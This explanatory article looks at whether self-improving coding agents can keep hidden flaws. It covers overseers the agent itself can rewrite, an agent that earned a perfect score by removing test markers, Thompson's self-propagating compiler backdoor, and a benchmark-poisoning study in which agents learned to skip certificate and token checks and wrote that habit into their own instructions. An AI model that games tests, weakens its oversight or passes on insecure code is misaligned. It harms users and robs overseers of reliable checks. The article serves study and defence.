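The Self-Improving Coding Agent had an overseer, a second language model that checked on the agent every 30 seconds by default. The overseer could send the agent a message, or stop it if it was stuck or had strayed from its task. People could follow every step on a web page.

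But the overseer was part of the scaffold, and Robeyns and colleagues say the agent could modify its oversight mechanisms along with everything else. They report no case in which the agent weakened its overseer. Still, an overseer that the agent can rewrite offers little protection if the agent has a reason to weaken it. Zhang and colleagues mention an alternative: an unmodifiable part that can evaluate the rest of the system and halt it.

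Sandboxes, logs and overseers guard against different things. A sandbox can stop an agent from deleting a stranger's files, but it would not have prevented the perfect score an agent got by removing the markers, because that edit happened inside the sandbox. The saved code shows exactly what the agent did, but someone has to read it. Reading the changes would be harder with systems that change their weights. Robeyns and colleagues expect such systems to be riskier and consider observation alone clearly inadequate for them.

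### The slower loop at AI companies

At AI companies, agents also help rewrite their own code, but the process is slower and involves people. According to Roesner and Kohno, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, has written a substantial part of its own later versions, and people review the code. Agents at these companies also help research and build the next model, so the process changes weights as well as code, although no single agent controls it.

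OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents, working alone, completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, so nine days of that use would cost about as much as a full run of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

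These figures describe tasks that researchers chose to give the agents. Some of the increase since March may come from people learning which tasks suit the agents. When an agent finishes 46% of such tasks, someone still has to notice the other 54% and deal with them.

The loop at a company differs from the experiments mainly because people are part of it. The Darwin Gödel Machine accepts or discards each child without human approval, whereas at a company people decide what to work on, review the changes and choose when to release a new version. This work takes longer as the amount of code to review grows. Zhang and colleagues warn that self-modifying systems could change faster than people can audit them. This could happen at a company even without a fully automatic loop, if its reviewers approved more and more code that they had not had time to understand.

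## Can a hidden flaw pass from one version to the next?

Reviewing code protects people only if the program they run matches the code the reviewers read. Reviewers read source code, the text that programmers write, but a computer runs an executable, the machine instructions that a compiler makes from that text. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained in his Turing Award lecture how a compiler could put a flaw into an executable and pass it on to later versions of itself, leaving no trace in the source code.

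### Thompson's three stages

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, began with a program that prints its own source code. He needed two facts about such programs: another program can write them, and they can carry any amount of extra text, which they reproduce along with the rest.

He next described things a compiler can do even though its source does not explain how. The compiler for the language C is itself a C program. In C, the characters `\n` stand for a new line, which the computer stores as the number 10, but the compiler's source does not contain that number. The relevant line is roughly "if the character after the backslash is n, use `\n`". This seemingly circular instruction works because an earlier version of the compiler, which already turns `\n` into 10, translates the line.

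Suppose a programmer wants a compiler to accept `\v` for a vertical tab. Adding the line "if the character is v, use `\v`" to the compiler's source would fail, because the existing compiler doesn't recognise `\v`. The programmer first writes the tab's number, 11, compiles that source and installs the result. The new compiler accepts `\v`, so the programmer can replace the 11 in the source with `\v`. From then on, each executable passes the number 11 to the next one, even though it no longer appears in the source.

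In his last stage, Thompson hid something harmful in the same way. He added two pieces of code to the compiler. One recognises the Unix `login` program and makes it accept a secret password for any user. The other recognises the compiler itself and inserts both pieces, using the self-printing technique to reproduce their text. He could then compile this source once, install the executable and restore the original source.

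Thompson kept the code, and Russ Cox, a developer of the Go programming language, eventually asked him for it. In *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, Cox (2023) describes running it on a simulated 1970s Unix system. The attack consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script.

| Source code | Compiled with | Size of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Original compiler | Original compiler | 10,724 bytes |
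| Compiler with Thompson's additions | Original compiler | 12,918 bytes |
| Original compiler | Altered compiler | 12,918 bytes |

In the last row, the new compiler was built from clean source but has the same extra 2,194 bytes as the altered compiler. Cox used it to compile the original source of `login`, then logged in as the system's administrator with the password "codenih". Reading the source of either program would not have revealed the flaw. Recompiling from clean source normally replaces a tampered executable with a clean one, but here the new executable had the flaw too.

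Thompson let one group at Bell Labs, where he worked, copy an altered compiler. A bug added a byte to the stored text each time the compiler compiled itself, and the group noticed that it was growing. They eventually broke the copying mechanism but, according to Thompson, never found out what it was. The corrected code that Cox ran does not grow.

### Compiling the compiler twice

Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects anyone from untrusted code. In 1998 Henry Spencer suggested a defence in a few sentences online. David A. Wheeler (not the David Wheeler who devised EDSAC's subroutine jump) developed it into a doctoral thesis, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), which uses a second compiler to check the first.

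Call the suspect compiler A and its source code S. In the simplest case, the supplier says that A came from compiling S with an earlier copy of A. The check then goes like this:

1. Compile S with A, and confirm that the result is an exact copy of A.
2. Compile S with a different compiler, T. Call the result B.
3. Compile S with B. Call the result C.
4. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

Thompson's compiler would pass step 1, which only confirms that the supplier has given the right source and settings. The later steps test for a hidden flaw. Different compilers made A and B, so their machine instructions differ. But if A has no hidden flaw, both carry out the program that S describes, so they should produce the same output when they compile S, and C should be identical to A. If A does have a hidden flaw, it cannot reach B, because A was not used to make B. For Thompson's compiler, step 3 should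 produce the clean file of 10,724 bytes, but the suspect file is 12,918 bytes.

If A came from a different compiler, its parent, step 2 uses the parent's source and step 3 uses A's.

For the test to work, T must not contain anything that alters this particular compilation, though it may be slow, produce code for another processor or be malicious in other ways. T must also interpret S as intended, including any unofficial extensions to the language. The compiler that S describes must always produce the same output from the same input. The tester also has to trust the computer that runs the steps and the program that compares the files.

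Wheeler proved from a formal version of these assumptions that if C and A are identical, then A corresponds to its source. He used one program to find the proof and another to check it. He also proved that C and A will always match under normal conditions, so a mismatch means that some assumption is false. The cause may be harmless, as when Cox compared two versions of the altered compiler and they differed in six bytes because each contained the name of the file it came from.

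Using T for everything would let anyone who tampered with it control every later version. When T serves as a check, an attacker has to compromise both compilers, and the defender can choose T after the attack. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including GCC, which is large and widely used, and a small Lisp compiler that had been maliciously corrupted.

A match does not show that the source is harmless. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* mentions a 2016 discovery that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding usage-reporting calls to the programs it compiled. Double-compiling would not typically catch this. A match makes the source worth reading, but people still have to read it.

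### Starting from 357 bytes

Another defence is to avoid inheriting an executable that nobody can read. Developers traditionally build versions of Linux from a set of ready-made executables, including a compiler. According to *The Full-Source Bootstrap*, in the manual for one such version, Guix, these executables total about 250 megabytes and are next to impossible to audit.

Guix now starts from a 357-byte program called hex0, which reads pairs of base-16 digits from a text file, ignores the comments and writes out the corresponding bytes. For example, a line in its own source contains "58" and a comment, and becomes the byte 58. Each byte of the program matches one pair of digits in the source, so a patient person could check the program against its source by eye.

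Hex0 builds a slightly more capable translator, which helps to build another, and so on until one can compile simple C. The chain then continues through a small C compiler and old versions of GCC to current software. In *The Full-Source Bootstrap*, a blog post announcing the change, Janneke (2023) counts more than 22,000 software packages that trace back to the 357 bytes. But Guix still used a ready-made program of about 25 megabytes to direct the first steps.

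*A fully reproducible C toolchain rooted on POSIX shell* (Huberdeau, 2026) replaces the executable seed with a shell, the program that runs typed commands on Unix-like systems. Its C compiler can build itself from readable files using any standard shell. According to NLnet's *Pnut*, this takes fewer steps and needs no separate seed for each type of processor. A shell is much larger than 357 bytes, but there are several independently written shells, so a builder can compare the results from different ones, as in double-compiling.

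It is easy to leave something out of such a chain. Zakaria (2026), in *A C++ toolchain from 357 bytes, in Bazel*, used a language model to finish a set of build tools that starts from hex0. He then had the build system list every program it ran but had not built, and the list contained hex0 and a ready-made shell. Both run on top of the operating system and the processor, and Thompson warned that flaws get harder to detect at lower levels.

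### Poisoned benchmarks

In September 2026 Roesner and Kohno asked whether coding agents that rewrite themselves could pick up and pass on a flaw in a similar way. They imagined an attacker who can only supply the benchmark the agent uses to judge its changes, and has no direct access to the agent or its model.

Their main test concerned secure web connections. A website presents a certificate to prove its identity, and a program that doesn't check it can connect to an impostor. Programmers sometimes have a good reason to skip the check, for example on an internal test server that issued its own certificate.

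The poisoned benchmark had five tasks that involved fetching a web page. All the test servers used certificates they had issued themselves, so an agent could pass only by turning off certificate checking. The tasks did not mention this. A clean benchmark was the same except that its servers had valid certificates.

The researchers let agents evolve on one benchmark or the other for 4 to 12 rounds. They then gave an agent from each run ten new tasks, three times each, and counted how many of the 30 solutions skipped the check. None of these tasks called for skipping it. They used three models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

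| Agent | Model | Insecure solutions after poisoned runs |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, with a changed prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 30 and 0 of 30 |
| | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 and 30 of 30 |
| | Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 30 and 0 of 30 |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 and 30 of 30 |
| | Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 (one run) |
| Hyperagents | Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 and 30 of 30 |

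None of the 240 solutions from eight clean runs skipped the check, which is good evidence that the poison caused the difference. The Self-Improving Coding Agent had no clean run with Sonnet 4.5, so that result lacks its own control.

The attack affected the Darwin Gödel Machine only after Roesner and Kohno changed the prompt the system uses to diagnose failures. The original prompt calls for general improvements and discourages fixes for only one kind of task. In early trials with that prompt, the system never produced the kind of tool the attack needed. Roesner and Kohno removed those instructions and encouraged the system to write tools that insert ready-made code. They stress that a real attacker could not have made these changes.

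Even then, the outcome depended on the model. With Qwen3.5-397B, the machine wrote a tool that produced insecure code and used it on the new tasks. With gpt-oss-120b, it wrote a similar tool in one of two runs but never used it. With Sonnet 4.5, it wrote tools that were safe unless someone chose the insecure option.

The other two agents needed no such change; they added lines to their own instructions. In the run with Sonnet 4.5, the Self-Improving Coding Agent told itself to provide a way to turn off the check "when needed", then turned the check off in every solution. During that run, the agent described this behaviour as a "security anti-pattern" and proposed a fix, but its committee of three language-model reviewers only asked for simpler wording, and the instruction remained.

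The habit also carried over to larger tasks, such as installing a software package, where fetching something from the web was not the main goal. The contaminated agents skipped the check in 13 to 15 of 15 solutions when the task mentioned a secure connection, and in 10 to 15 of 15 when only the web address indicated one.

Other flaws spread less reliably. One benchmark taught agents to accept login tokens (small files that prove who a user is) without verifying the signature. The altered Darwin Gödel Machine then produced this flaw in 43 of 48 solutions, compared with 35 for Hyperagents and 15 for the Self-Improving Coding Agent. Another benchmark, which required a hidden way to export all of a program's records, succeeded in only one of five runs, and in that run 12 of 30 solutions had the flaw. The researchers suspect that an attack works best when the flaw is a common shortcut that has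 legitimate uses and that the model knows but avoids by default.

### Removing the flaw

Roesner and Kohno then took one contaminated agent of each kind and let it continue evolving on a different benchmark:

| Benchmark used next | Darwin Gödel Machine (changed prompt) | Self-Improving Coding Agent | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same poisoned one | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Clean version | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
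| General security tests, plus one on certificates | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Tests that penalise this exact flaw | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The contamination therefore survived evolution on the clean benchmark in all three cases, though each was run only once. Code that skips the certificate check still works on a server with a valid certificate, so the clean tests gave the agents no reason to change it. The general security tests failed because the added task did not mention a secure connection, and the agents often solved it without using the insecure tool or instructions.

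Only tests designed for this flaw had much effect, and a defender would have to know what the flaw was before writing them. Even with those tests, only Hyperagents deleted the bad instruction. The Self-Improving Coding Agent made the instruction conditional, and the Darwin Gödel Machine added a safe tool but kept the insecure one.

In *EVOMAL* (2026), Wu, Shi and colleagues found similar persistence in agents that copy code from a shared library. Three of six models kept spreading malicious code after the researchers had removed the original examples.

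Prevention had mixed results too. A stronger model was not enough, since Sonnet 4.5 resisted in one system and failed in two. In early trials, its skill made it more vulnerable because it searched the project's history and found the hidden tests and the insecure model answers. The researchers then closed that leak.

Security-related names in a task helped prevent the token flaw, and every solution to those tasks was free of it. The names did not reliably prevent the certificate flaw. For example, a contaminated Hyperagents agent still skipped the certificate check in a function named `secure_fetch`.

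In another trial, the researchers gave the Self-Improving Coding Agent an extra reviewer, told to veto insecure changes. In the first round, the reviewer approved turning off the check because the tests required it, and half the solutions to new tasks were insecure. In the next round, it required trying a verified connection first, and all the solutions were safe. Roesner and Kohno suggest a veto that disregards benchmark scores, but they did not test one.

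The Darwin Gödel Machine's original prompt may have been the best protection, although its designers wrote it to stop agents from specialising too closely in a benchmark, not for security. The researchers varied the models as well as the systems, so the models may account for some of the difference.

### What to trust first

Thompson's flaw works the same way every time, so a single mismatched byte is reason to suspect it, and one login with the secret password confirms it. The agents' flaw appears only some of the time, at a rate that depends on the model, the scaffold and the wording of the task. The Self-Improving Coding Agent ignored token signatures in 15 of 48 solutions, or 31%. If every solution carried that risk independently, a tester who checked three would have about a one-in-three chance of missing the flaw, and a tester who checked ten would have about a 2% chance.

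In other ways the agents' flaw is easier to deal with. It sits in the scaffold as ordinary text, and Roesner and Kohno expect standard code-scanning tools to find blatant examples like theirs. Restoring the original scaffold also removes it, because the model's weights never changed. Thompson's compiler, by contrast, would reinsert its flaw the next time anyone used it to compile clean source.

Double-compiling does not transfer well to agents because it depends on a source text that fully determines what the executable should do. An agent's benchmark does not determine its next scaffold. Two runs from the same start on the same tasks produced different tools and instructions, so a tester has no exact answer to compare with. A tester can compare how often the old and new agents write insecure code, as the researchers did, but this method only works for flaws that somebody has thought to look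 for.

A second model could review the first one's changes, much as T checks A, but both models might share the same flaw. Wheeler discusses an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written independently to the same specification tended to fail on the same inputs. He replies that double-compiling is meant to detect a deliberate attack, which two unrelated compilers are very unlikely to share by accident. That reply is weaker for language models, because the certificate attack exploits a shortcut that many of them probably learned from the same public code.

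For compilers, the starting point can be 357 bytes that a person has read, or two unrelated compilers that agree. An agent's starting scaffold and a small benchmark can also be short enough to read, though reviewers would have to notice what the benchmark's tests force an agent to do. Anyone who keeps the scaffold and benchmark can discard a suspect agent and evolve a new one. But nobody can read the model's billions of weights or build the model up from a seed small enough to check by eye. Roesner and Kohno assumed that the model was sound, and users of these agents have to assume the same.
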